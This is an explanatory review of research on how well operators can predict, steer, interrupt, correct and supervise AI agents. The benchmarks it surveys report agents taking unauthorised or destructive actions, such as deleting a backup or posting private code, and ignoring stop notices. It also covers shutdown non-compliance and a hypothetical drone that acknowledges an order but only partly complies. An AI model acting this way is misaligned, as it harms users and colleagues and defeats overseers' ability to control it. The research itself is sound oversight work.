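An operator may need to predict whether an agent will succeed, what it will do next, what else it will change along the way, or how it will respond to a correction. Researchers have mostly studied predictions of success, though mainly for single answers. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (2022), participants watched a simple agent move through a small grid of rooms and guessed whether it would reach its goal from a new starting point. The three groups, of 17 to 21 people, were right 63% to 69% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret without the agent's success rate, because if the agent had succeeded in two thirds of the cases, always guessing success would have done about as well.

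People have also predicted agents' next actions. In *RACCER* (2023), participants saw ten situations from a game, what the agent did in each, and what changes would have made it act differently. They then predicted its action in ten new situations and were right 76% of the time. Both studies used reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and reward and choose from a short list of moves. A language-model agent can write almost any command, so an experimenter would have to group its actions into categories, such as editing a file or asking the operator a question.

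For language-model agents, the closest evidence is about trust. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people used agents for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying credit card bills. The agents first wrote a plan, which served as a forecast of their actions. Users easily misplaced their trust when a plan merely seemed plausible.

None of these experiments asked people to predict an agent's side effects or its response to a correction. To test predictions of side effects, an experimenter could ask operators to list every file, account and message that a run will affect, then run the agent in a copy of the environment and compare the list with what changed. The score would have to penalize false alarms as well as omissions, or operators could do well by listing everything. The students who were surprised when OpenClaw saved an extra file would probably have left it off their lists.

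The experiment by Karvonen and colleagues could be adapted to test whether operators can predict the effect of their own corrections. The researchers ran each prompt many times before and after an edit, and asked whether the edit would change how often a behaviour occurred by at least 30 percentage points. An experimenter could pause an agent, show the operator a proposed correction and ask how much difference it will make, then continue several copies of the agent from that point with the correction and several without.

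No published study seems to have tested how well people forecast long agent runs. *AgentGUI* (2026) comes close, but it tested comprehension of finished runs. Eight people answered questions about what agents had done, how long it took and what files they produced. Stopping each recording halfway and asking people to predict the rest would turn it into a forecasting test.

Long runs may be much harder to predict than single answers. *Atlas* (2026) reports interviews with 12 researchers and research engineers whose agent runs lasted from under 30 minutes to more than 19 hours. The interviewees' plans set the overall task but not which hypotheses to prioritise or how to resolve ambiguities. Even after a run, they had trouble working out how its outputs served their research goal.

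Rabanser and colleagues say it is an open question whether users perceive agents' reliability accurately. They propose following users over time to see whether experience improves their estimates, and testing whether people judge an agent more accurately when shown its measured reliability than when shown its stated confidence.

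## How closely results follow the operator's instructions

Most benchmarks measure an AI model's best performance. An operator also needs to know how much of that performance they can get by asking for it, because a very capable model can still be hard to direct, even for someone who knows exactly what they want.

### What a model can produce and what a user can get

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, separate producibility, which concerns what a model is able to produce, from steerability, which concerns how well a user with a particular goal can guide it there. Suppose the best conceivable image for a user's purpose scores 10, the best image the model can produce scores 9, and the image the user actually gets scores 5. The user has lost five points. One of them is the producibility gap, since no instruction could have recovered it. The other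 four are the steerability gap. In general,

r\*(X) − r(h) = [r\*(X) − r\*(S)] + [r\*(S) − r(h)]

Here r is the user's score for an output, X is the set of all possible outputs, S is the set of outputs the model can produce, h is the output the user gets, and r\* is the highest score in a set. The first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap.

Researchers rarely know exactly what a user wants, or the best output a model could have produced for them. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by sampling an output from a model, showing it to a person and asking them to get the same model to reproduce it. Because the model has already produced that output once, any difference between it and the person's result is a failure of steering.

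In one study, 277 people used ten image models to try to match 554 goal images, with five attempts at each. Separate raters found 60% of the attempts unsatisfactory. The fifth image was closer to the goal than the first only 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Poor descriptions were part of the problem, but the model also often missed something the user had written. For 54% of first attempts, raters thought the prompt described the goal image better than it described the image the model made from it. People also seem to have learned little from seeing the results. When GPT-4o rewrote their first prompts the same number of times, without seeing the goal or any other image, it achieved 52% as much improvement as people did. About half of their progress could therefore have come from having more tries.

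A smaller study asked 62 people to make five language models reproduce rewritten news headlines. Participants' last headline was closer to the goal than their first only 47% of the time. They could not use words from the goal headline unless the original also contained them. This rule stopped them from dictating the answer, but also made the task harder than ordinary use.

These models date from 2022 to 2024, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Another experiment, with 500 people and the early image model Stable Diffusion 1.4, suggests that results also depend on how people steer the model. Instead of rewriting their prompt, some participants kept their current image or chose one of two variations on it. The researchers used reinforcement learning with simulated users to decide how large the variations should be. From the first image to the last, similarity rose by an average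 of 0.053 with this method, compared with 0.025 for rewriting prompts. For abstract tile patterns, which are hard to put into words, the gains were 0.072 and 0.029 respectively.

The paper's "more than 2x" improvement refers to these gains, not to how close people ended up to the goal. The gains from rewriting prompts have large standard errors (0.010 and 0.015), so the true ratio could be quite different.

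Steerability is a poor measure on its own, because a model that can produce only one image is perfectly steerable. Vafa and colleagues showed a milder version of this when they limited the random seeds that one model could use, which made it easier to steer but less able to match images from other models. Similarly, an agent with no permissions never oversteps, but it can't do anything useful either.

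### Errors along and across the intended direction

*A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model doing too little of what the user asked and doing something else as well. A single score for the gap between request and result doesn't show which happened. The paper treats a text as a point in a "goal space", where each dimension is a measurable attribute scaled from 0 to 1. The source is the original text, the goal is what the user wants and the result is what the model returns. Steering error is the straight-line distance from goal to result.

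For example, let the first number be reading difficulty and the second formality. A text starts at (0.5, 0.5). The user wants it harder to read but no more formal, so the goal is (0.7, 0.5). The model returns a text at (0.6, 0.7).

- The shortfall in reading difficulty is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.
- The side effect on formality is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2.
- The steering error is √(0.1² + 0.2²), or about 0.22.

Chang and colleagues then scale the two parts. Miscalibration is the shortfall or overshoot divided by the size of the requested change. Here it is 0.1/0.2 = 0.5, because the model made half the requested change. Orthogonality is the side effect divided by the distance the text actually moved. That distance is also about 0.22, so orthogonality is about 0.89, which means most of the movement was in a direction other than the one requested.

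With more dimensions, let d be the requested change (goal minus source), m the actual change (result minus source) and e the error (goal minus result). Then

miscalibration = |e·d| / ‖d‖²

orthogonality = ‖e − (e·d/‖d‖²)d‖ / ‖m‖

The main test used fixed formulas to measure reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. The researchers asked models from the GPT, Llama 3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 families to rewrite each of 64 texts towards 32 goals. The median steering error of Llama 3.3 70B was 0.452, compared with 0.770 for results picked at random. Larger models were better at judging how much to change. In the Llama family, median miscalibration fell from 0.667 for an 8B model to 0.455 for a 70B model. Side effects, measured as orthogonality, hardly improved with size, and the lowest median for any model was 0.718.

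Orthogonality rises when the model changes attributes nobody mentioned, and also when it changes the requested ones in the wrong proportions. Each goal involved changing three of the four attributes, so 0.718 does not mean that 72% of the change affected unmentioned attributes. If a user asks for a text to be 0.2 more formal and 0.4 longer, and the model makes it 0.4 more formal and 0.2 longer, orthogonality is 0.6 even though only the requested attributes changed. An operator would probably mind this much less than a change to something they wanted left alone.

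A two-attribute analysis provides clearer evidence of unrequested changes. When a prompt asked Llama 3.3 70B for a harder text and didn't mention formality, the model tended to make the text more formal too. Its steering error was also higher when the user wanted difficulty and formality to move in opposite directions (0.535) than when they wanted both to move the same way (0.404).

Among the three remedies Chang and colleagues tried, more detailed prompts often reduced miscalibration, but side effects remained severe, even with an instruction to change nothing else. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four tries, the small Llama 3.1 8B had a median error of 0.404, lower than any tested model achieved with a single try. The model was therefore capable of better rewrites, which makes this partly a steerability gap. But each doubling of the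 number of tries lowered the error by at most 0.031. An agent could use this method only in a copy of its environment, because actions such as sending an email can't be undone.

The third remedy was reinforcement learning. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on a simpler task with two attributes, only one of which the user wanted to change. These are the average scores:

| Version of the model | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
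|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Before training, best of 128 tries | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained only to reduce orthogonality | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training made the model much better at making the requested change but did not reduce its side effects. The untrained model had avoided some side effects by returning the text unchanged for 13% of prompts, which the trained model no longer did.

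### What changes when the result is an action

Both studies measure single outputs, which the user can inspect and throw away. An agent's results are changes to files, accounts and other people's work, and the goal includes limits on what the agent may touch.

Suppose the user in the branch-deletion example has five old branches on their machine and three on the shared server, and wants only the local ones deleted. The agent deletes four of the local branches and all three remote ones.

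| | Rewriting a text | Cleaning up branches |
|---|---|---|
| Source | (0.5, 0.5) | Five old local branches, three old remote ones |
| Goal | (0.7, 0.5) | No old local branches, three old remote ones |
| Result | (0.6, 0.7) | One old local branch, no old remote ones |
| Shortfall | 0.1 | One local branch left over |
| Side effect | 0.2 | Three remote branches gone |
| Steering error | 0.22 | No sensible unit |

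The same arithmetic would give an error of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2 branches, which is meaningless. The user can delete the leftover branch in seconds, but a colleague may have lost a week's work with one of the others. Any measure of distance would need to weight errors by importance and reversibility, and people would disagree about the weights.

The split into shortfall and side effect still works as long as someone settles what the user meant before scoring the run. If the user had wanted the remote branches deleted too, those three deletions would count as success. One mistake can also cause both a shortfall and a side effect. In another case from Anthropic's incident log, a user typed "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Deleting the wrong job would leave the user's job running and remove someone else's.

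Researchers also have to look widely enough to find the side effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 reported incidents and exploits in which agents harmed files and found that 42% involved harm outside the project. Comparing the project folder before and after the run would miss that harm. It would also miss an agent reading a password, which changes no files.

### Counting unauthorised actions

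Several 2026 benchmarks list what the agent may or may not do, which avoids having to measure how far a result is from the instructions. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) defines "collateral damage" as the changes an agent makes that it had no authority to make. Its 201 tasks involve email, calendars and support tickets. In one, the user asks the agent to reply to a customer, and also commenting on a linked internal ticket counts as collateral damage.

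Across 11 models and 2,211 runs, agents met the goal in 89.2% of runs and made unauthorised changes in 15.2%. The rate of unauthorised changes varied widely even among models with similar success rates. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but DeepSeek made unauthorised changes in 23.9% and GPT-5.4 in 7.5%.

In the same benchmark, 12.8% of successful runs included unauthorised changes, but most of these came from 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks. On these tasks, the agent should ask what the user means before changing anything, but the scoring treats the goal as met whatever the agent does. Agents changed something without asking in 38.8% of runs on these tasks. On the other 156 tasks, only 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change, which is a fairer estimate of how often an agent does a clearly specified job but also does something extra.

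A rule requiring confirmation reduced collateral damage by 52–71% in three models, but those models also met the goal 13 to 17 percentage points less often. An operator can therefore use such a rule to reduce side effects, but the shortfall will be larger, much as it was for the model trained only against side effects.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, list forbidden actions instead of permitted ones. They built 286 tasks from 44 real cases. In one, a user asks an agent to find the cause of a programming error and consult a forum, and the agent posts the user's private code there. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 in three kinds of agent software. The agents took a forbidden action in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and in almost the same share of the runs that completed the task. Setting the models to reason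 longer made almost no difference overall.

Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This doesn't prove that asking prevented overstepping, because the researchers did not assign agents to ask, and agents may ask more on some tasks than on others.

With a list of permitted actions, every unlisted change counts as overstepping, including help the user might have welcomed, while a list of forbidden actions omits anything its writers did not foresee. Neither benchmark estimates how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the tasks around situations that encourage it. *ScopeBench* (2026) is the most extreme example, with 30 security tasks that an agent can complete only by crossing a stated boundary. Agents crossed it in an estimated 13% to 66% of runs, depending on the model.

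### Whether stating the limits helps

The most direct evidence of steerability comes from running the same task with and without an instruction. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with programming tasks much like the branch clean-up. In one, the user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, but another is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of some production passwords. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, deleted all five.

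The researchers wrote two versions of 76 tasks, identical except for a paragraph stating what the user had agreed to. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs with the paragraph and 15.8% without it. For GLM-4.6, another model in Claude Code, the figures were 0.0% and 17.1%. An explicit limit can therefore work very well. But when the researchers varied the wording, files and other features across a broader set of tasks, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

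The software around the model made an even larger difference. On the full set of 500 tasks, Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code with its permission checks off, but in only 1.1% in OpenHands, an agent program that asks before continuing. OpenHands also had a slightly higher completion rate across models (75% compared with 70%), so it did not overstep less by completing less work. An operator who wants fewer side effects may gain more by changing the program than by rewriting the request.

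Qu and colleagues could score only limits they could list in advance, and operators face the same difficulty when writing instructions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested whether people outside the software industry could set useful limits beforehand. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting things.

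The rule-setting group blocked about 40% of the excess actions, compared with about 60% for people who approved or denied every action individually. The rule-setters had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later, and they usually said yes when asked. Users had approved 133 of the 148 excess actions that went ahead. Yan assigned some later recruits only to the rule-setting group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

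Some of those actions may also have been welcome. When the assistant asked one group of 31 people whether it should phone the airport to confirm a flight, all of them agreed, although the task had not called for it. An unrequested action is not always unwanted, so a test's designers have to decide which of the two to count as a side effect.

The three benchmarks of unauthorised actions use instructions that researchers wrote, and Yan's participants set rules for a scripted assistant. None of these studies measures what operators can get a real agent to do with instructions in their own words. The reproduction task could be adapted to measure this. An experimenter would run an agent in a copied environment, show an operator the state before and after, and ask them to write an instruction that produces the same changes and no others. The experimenter would then run that instruction several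 times from the same starting point, count missing and extra changes separately, and list any irreversible ones individually. Repeating the runs without the operator's stated limits would show whether those limits had any effect. The results would still somewhat overstate how well operators can steer agents, because seeing the final state would show them exactly what to leave unchanged.

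## How agents respond when interrupted or corrected

Even a careful instruction can prove incomplete or wrong once an agent is working, so operators also need to be able to redirect the agent partway through a task. How the agent should respond depends on what the operator wants to change.

### Stop, pause, add, revise and retract

The table shows five kinds of interruption, with messages that a user might send while an agent cleans up old branches.

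| Interruption | Example | Correct response |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | "Stop." | Start nothing new, end the running command if possible, and report truthfully what has already happened |
| Pause | "Wait while I check something." | Start nothing new, keep the work as it is, and later resume at the same step |
| Add | "Also keep anything from this week." | Apply the new requirement to the remaining work, and report or repair earlier work that breaks it |
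| Revise | "I meant the website project, not the app." | Replace the wrong detail and redo whatever depended on it |
| Retract | "You don't need to keep the March ones after all." | Drop that condition and keep the others |

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between adding, revising and retracting. Roughly, retracting means withdrawing a condition, whereas withdrawing the whole task would be a stop, and withdrawing a permission counts as adding because it gives the agent a new limit. An agent that misses a retraction usually just works under a needless restriction, while an agent that misses a new limit may do harm.

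An agent can't respond to a message until the model receives it, which may take longer than the operator expects. GitHub's documentation for developers building on its Copilot agent describes two ways to deliver a message to a busy agent. A steering message takes effect during the current turn (everything the agent does in response to one message), but only after any tool call the agent has already committed to. A queued message, which is the default, waits until the turn is over. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, steering is the default there, but it doesn't interrupt a running tool call either.

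In the branch clean-up, a queued "only the local ones" would therefore reach the model only after the agent had finished the whole job.

### Stopping a running agent

A stop command can fail because of the software around the model, whatever the model does. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) says that once the software accepts a stop command, it should guarantee that no tool starts and no new request goes to the model. It should also close open approval prompts, stop subagents, and later give the model only accurate information about the interrupted work.

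Joshi's own agent software failed the last of these requirements. When Joshi pressed Ctrl+C during a 30-second command, the software immediately reported "aborted before completion", but the command kept running and finished. This happened in all three trials, which used a mode that handles a single request. If the command had been deleting branches, the operator would have thought that some had not been deleted.

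Keyboard shortcuts can also behave unexpectedly. According to GitHub, each press of Ctrl+C in Copilot removes one queued message, and Ctrl+C cancels the current operation only once the queue is empty. If someone queues two corrections and then decides to stop the agent, the first press will delete a correction while the agent keeps running.

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether models obey an instruction to stop when it is delivered as text. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each ran a harmless check of a server's disk space, memory and running processes. After the first or second command, the experimenter inserted a notice telling any AI agent to stop, issue no further commands and report back. The notice appeared at the end of a command's output in 20 runs and as a message in the conversation in another 20.

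None of the 40 runs stopped after the notice. The agents acknowledged it every time it came as a message and never when it came in command output. Either way, they ran about 2.5 more commands on average, which was roughly the rest of the task.

Gemini 2.5 Flash did much better, stopping in 16 of 20 runs with the notice in command output. In a simulated task with six models, Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, but the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, each stopped in five or fewer. Munirathinam then had the surrounding software check for the notice and end the run, which worked in all 120 runs. This is unsurprising, since the software never gives the model another turn, but it is still a good reason for a stop button to act on the software instead of sending the model a request.

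Ignoring a notice in command output isn't clearly wrong, because hostile instructions can arrive the same way, and any web page could halt an agent that obeyed such text. The 20 runs in which the GPT-4o models acknowledged a message and continued are harder to excuse. But those models date from 2024 and finishing the task did no harm, so the runs are weak evidence about how current models respond when an operator tells them to stop.

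In some other tests, models have failed to comply with shutdown instructions. Researchers disagree about whether this reflects self-preservation, a drive to finish the task or unclear instructions.

Even a stop mechanism that always works needs someone to use it. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal analysis, includes one scenario in which the person best placed to act lacks the necessary permissions, and another in which a pilot continues an unstable landing approach even though a rule requires them to abandon it.

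### Pausing and resuming

Pausing an agent is useful only if it can resume the work. *ContinuityBench* tests this by interrupting GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash partway through tasks and having them continue from that point. Interruption cut the average success rate from 41.7% to 28.0%.

The test is closer to a handover than to a brief pause, because the resuming agent gets either no record of the earlier work, a structured summary, or the summary plus a full history of actions. Adding the full history did not clearly help. The summary alone did better in 11 of 18 comparisons, close to an even split. A pause that preserves the model's full context should do less damage, though the relevant files or accounts may have changed in the meantime.

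*IHBench* (Tang, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem in voice agents that follow fixed procedures, such as scheduling a medical appointment. It tests whether the agent answers the interruption, returns to the correct step and avoids repeating what the caller has already heard. How well agents recovered depended strongly on the type of interruption. As conversations grew longer, performance fell about 3.3 times as fast for models with publicly available weights as for closed models.

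### Changing the task partway through

Zou and colleagues' InterruptBench tests how agents respond to additions, revisions and retractions. Its 165 tasks take place on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum and a map. For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a first request that was incomplete, wrong or too restrictive, and a later message that corrected it. The researchers reviewed all of these.

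They first ran each agent on the flawed request to see how many actions it took. Then they replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. For comparison, they judged the original run, which never received the message, against the corrected request. These are the numbers of tasks solved with and without the message:

| Model | Add: with / without | Revise: with / without | Retract: with / without |
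|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 91 / 22 | 89 / 4 | 85 / 50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73 / 22 | 68 / 7 | 64 / 43 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63 / 14 | 61 / 8 | 62 / 29 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 49 / 19 | 43 / 3 | 49 / 27 |
| Qwen3 | 44 / 14 | 43 / 1 | 47 / 33 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 / 14 | 29 / 4 | 32 / 21 |

When a requirement was added, Opus 4.5 solved 55% of the tasks if it received the message announcing the change and 13% if it didn't, a gain of 42 percentage points. The gain was 52 points for revisions and 21 for retractions. Receiving a retraction probably helps less because an agent that still obeys the unnecessary condition can reach the right answer anyway.

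Zou and colleagues meant every message to be essential, but agents sometimes succeeded without one, which suggests that some messages weren't. Subtracting those successes mostly corrects for this.

The 74 tasks that Opus failed even with the added requirement are harder to interpret. None of the comparison runs began with the complete request, so Opus might have failed some of these tasks however the user had worded them. The researchers nonetheless call interruption handling a persistent bottleneck.

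In one example, the agent did fail to adapt. The user asked how walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University compared, then added partway through that the trip should start from Randyland, another place in Pittsburgh. In the unsuccessful run, the map still had the old starting point in its "From" field, so the agent reported times for the wrong route. In the successful run, the agent changed the field and recalculated the route before answering.

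To measure how quickly agents adapt, Zou and colleagues use

SR(k) = tasks solved within k actions of the message ÷ all tasks

For Opus with added requirements, SR(10) was about 50% and SR(30) about 55%, so roughly nine in ten of its eventual successes came within ten actions. That may be quick enough for comparing routes, but it is too slow if the agent's next action deletes something. SR(k) also measures only when the agent reaches the goal, so it misses anything else the agent does on the way.

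The paper also reports how success depends on when the message arrives, but those results look unreliable. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical scores on all five websites at three of the four interruption points, which is probably a copying error.

InterruptBench's messages only supply information and never include an instruction to stop, so a high score doesn't show that an operator could halt the agent. Nobody seems to have published scores for newer models, which would probably solve more of the tasks.

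### Interrupting a model while it reasons

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and an operator may want to interrupt that too. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) interrupted several open models 10% to 90% of the way through their reasoning on maths and programming problems. They either ended the reasoning and asked for an answer, asked the model to hurry, or corrected the problem. The models failed in three ways.

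- Reasoning leakage followed orders to answer. Models often continued their reasoning inside the answer, which could be up to ten times its usual length. In programming tasks, some of the reasoning ended up in comments in the code.
- Panic followed requests to hurry. Models sometimes ended their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer. In one lottery problem, GPT-OSS-20B had already worked out that 115 of the 210 possible draws win a prize, which makes the answer 1/115. After the request to hurry, it wrote 1/105.
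- Self-doubt followed corrections. Models questioned whether the correction was right and carried on with the original problem, even though their instructions had told them to expect updates. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late.

Larger models did not always do better. In the tests of hurrying, GPT-OSS-120B panicked 53% of the time, compared with 31% for the 20B version.

Wu and colleagues reduced self-doubt by adding a sentence in the model's voice stating that it had verified the update came from the user. This fully solved the problem on the two easier sets of maths questions, but only partly on harder maths and programming. When an agent reads web pages and files, a planted instruction could contain the same claim, so the software would have to mark the operator's messages in a way that other text can't copy.

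These models had no tools and most were fairly small. Commercial providers don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning, so the researchers could only approximate the test on GPT-5.4 Mini, by turning off its built-in reasoning and having it reason in its answer instead. They saw the same three failures.

Models did better when the researchers sent the correction as a separate user message than when it appeared in the models' reasoning without the extra sentence, so self-doubt may be less of a problem for operators whose products deliver messages between steps.

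### Corrections during real programming work

Evidence from everyday use is more encouraging, although the corrections came from software rather than people. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that monitors programming agents and sends them corrections when it detects a problem. In one case, a user asked for a particular code-review tool, but the agent began reading the code itself. After the system sent a correction, the agent used the tool.

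An AI judge decided whether each agent had stopped the unwanted behaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps. Agents recovered in 91% of 5,194 runs with one correction and in 79% of 5,360 runs with several. The researchers checked a sample of the failures by hand and found that the agent had ignored the correction in 37% of them.

These recovery rates overstate the effect of the corrections, because some agents would have recovered without them. Nanda and colleagues noticed that agents had sometimes already recovered when a late correction arrived. They also compared two groups of runs, where the system checked both for problems but sent corrections in only one. It found a problem in 18.6% of checks without corrections and 15.1% with them, a reduction of about a fifth. That probably understates the effect, since the checks include problems that appeared before any correction could have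 prevented them. The true benefit is likely to be between this reduction and the recovery rates.

### The Correction Impact Ratio

An agent can accept a correction without changing much of what it does. Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, calls this "correction absorption" and proposes a way to measure it, as part of a framework for military AI agents:

Correction Impact Ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour

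A ratio of 1 means the correction had its full effect, and 0 means it had none. Sahoo would certify a system only if its ratio was at least 0.9 for large corrections and 0.6 for moderate ones.

In an invented example, eight surveillance drones are watching a river crossing when an enemy feeds them false data about a valuable target nearby. The commander tells them to disregard the data. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40% of its sensor time away from the target area, so its ratio is 0.4. A commander relying on the acknowledgement would think the drone had complied.

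When an operator tells an agent to disregard a target, the intended change is easy to state if "disregard" means spending no sensor time on the target. It is much harder to state for a correction such as "be more careful with the shared server". The operator can address this by writing down the intended result, as something countable, before seeing how the agent responds. To measure the actual change, the corrected run must then be compared with runs that continue from the same point without the correction, since the agent might have changed course anyway.

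Another option is to use agents that had the right instruction from the start as the standard:

ratio = (result with correction − result without) ÷ (result with full instruction from the start − result without)

In InterruptBench, the ratio depends heavily on the choice of intended result. If the intended result is for Opus 4.5 to solve all 165 tasks with added requirements, its ratio is (91 − 22)/(165 − 22), or 0.48. But that counts tasks Opus can't do at all as failures of the correction. Suppose Opus would have solved 110 tasks if given the full request from the start. Using 110 as the intended result gives a ratio of (91 − 22)/(110 − 22), or 0.78.

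A ratio above 1 means that the agent changed its behavior more than the operator intended. Suppose an agent is about to delete five local branches and three remote ones, and the user types "only the local ones". The correction should save three branches. If the agent abandons the clean-up, it saves eight, and the ratio is 8/3, or about 2.7. Colleagues' work on the remote branches is safe, but the user still has to delete the local ones. Sahoo's composite score caps this ratio's contribution, so overshooting doesn't lower the score.

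The ratio should count only change in the intended direction, or an agent that changed something else by the same amount would score 1. The ratio's distance from 1 (0.6 for the drone) is then the miscalibration that Chang and colleagues measured in rewritten texts. It leaves out side effects, which again need a separate score.

An agent can also achieve a good ratio and still do serious harm. If it saves two of the three remote branches, its ratio of 0.67 passes Sahoo's threshold for a moderate correction, but a colleague has still lost a branch. For stop commands, counting the agent's new actions after the command is simpler, since there should be none.

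Sahoo also suggests testing agents during operation with small, harmless corrections that look like routine commands. This could reveal that an agent has stopped responding to its operator. Passing the test would be weaker evidence that the operator can still correct the agent, because an agent that accepts trivial corrections may still absorb one that conflicts with its assessment of the situation, as the drone did.

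## Whether supervisors notice errors

An operator can't correct a mistake without noticing it first. Researchers measure whether supervisors notice errors by planting some in a test. They use these planted errors, called seeded faults, because they can't count the natural errors that everyone missed.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an experimenter plants faults in 20 of 100 changes made by a coding agent, then shows all 100 to two supervisors. Each supervisor flags the changes that look wrong.

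| | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (faulty changes flagged) | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Misses (faulty changes accepted) | 4 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| False alarms (correct changes flagged) | 8 of 80 | 40 of 80 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.12 | 1.28 |
| Criterion, c | 0.22 | −0.64 |

B catches more faults, but only by also flagging half of the correct work. Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell faulty work from correct work (sensitivity) from how readily they flag anything (the criterion). If H is the hit rate and FA the false-alarm rate, then

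d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½[Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes 1.28. A d′ of 0 means the person flags correct work as often as faulty work. A negative c means they flag work readily, and a positive c means they flag it reluctantly.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who oversee AI. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to tests of people checking AI-assisted work, and warns that scoring only hits rewards suspicion. It recommends including true but surprising statements alongside the errors. In a test with agents, these could be unusual but correct actions.

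Tests with few faults also need a small correction. Someone who catches all four faults in a test has a hit rate of 1, which makes d′ infinite. Adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of faults gives a hit rate of 4.5/5, or 0.9.

The best criterion depends on how common faults are and what each kind of mistake costs. If correct decisions carry no extra reward, a supervisor should flag a change when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a faulty change as from a correct one, where

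β = [(1 − p)/p] × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

and p is the share of changes that are faulty. If one change in 100 is faulty and a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, β is 0.99, so the supervisor should flag anything that looks even slightly more like a fault than not.

If one change in 100 had a fault and supervisor A's hit and false-alarm rates stayed the same, A would raise about 12 false alarms for every fault caught, compared with one for every two faults caught in the test. Few people would keep flagging as often with so many false alarms, and A might well start flagging less. Hit rates from a test with many faults may therefore overestimate how often supervisors catch faults in ordinary work, where faults are rarer.

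### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains why people who supervise good machines might be poor at catching the machines' failures. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to a person. That person has to watch for faults and take over when one occurs, and automation makes both jobs harder.

Bainbridge cites vigilance studies from as early as 1950 as showing that even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller may also compensate for a developing fault, which hides the fault until it is out of control.

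Taking over is hard because skills fade without use, and operators usually have to take over when conditions are abnormal and require more skill. They also lack a feel for the current situation. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get this feel.

Bainbridge concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the basic monitoring, which leaves the question of who will notice when the alarm fails. She argued from earlier research on process plants and cockpits and did not run an experiment.

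### Complacency in the laboratory

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments in which a total of 40 people each spent four 30-minute sessions on a simple computer flight simulation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) details what appears to be the first experiment, which involved 24 of these people.

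Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the computer monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred in every ten-minute block. The computer caught and fixed most of them, and the participant had ten seconds to catch each of the others. When the computer missed one, its green "OK" light stayed on.

In the constant-reliability group, the computer caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every block for half the participants and nine for the other half. For the second group, its reliability switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The second group was soon catching more than 80% of the malfunctions the computer missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. The difference became substantial after about 20 minutes, according to the 1993 paper.

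Within the constant group, people with less reliable automation, who had seven malfunctions to catch in each block, did not do significantly better than people who had two, although the groups were so small that the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. When the experimenters turned the automatic monitoring off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but still didn't catch up.

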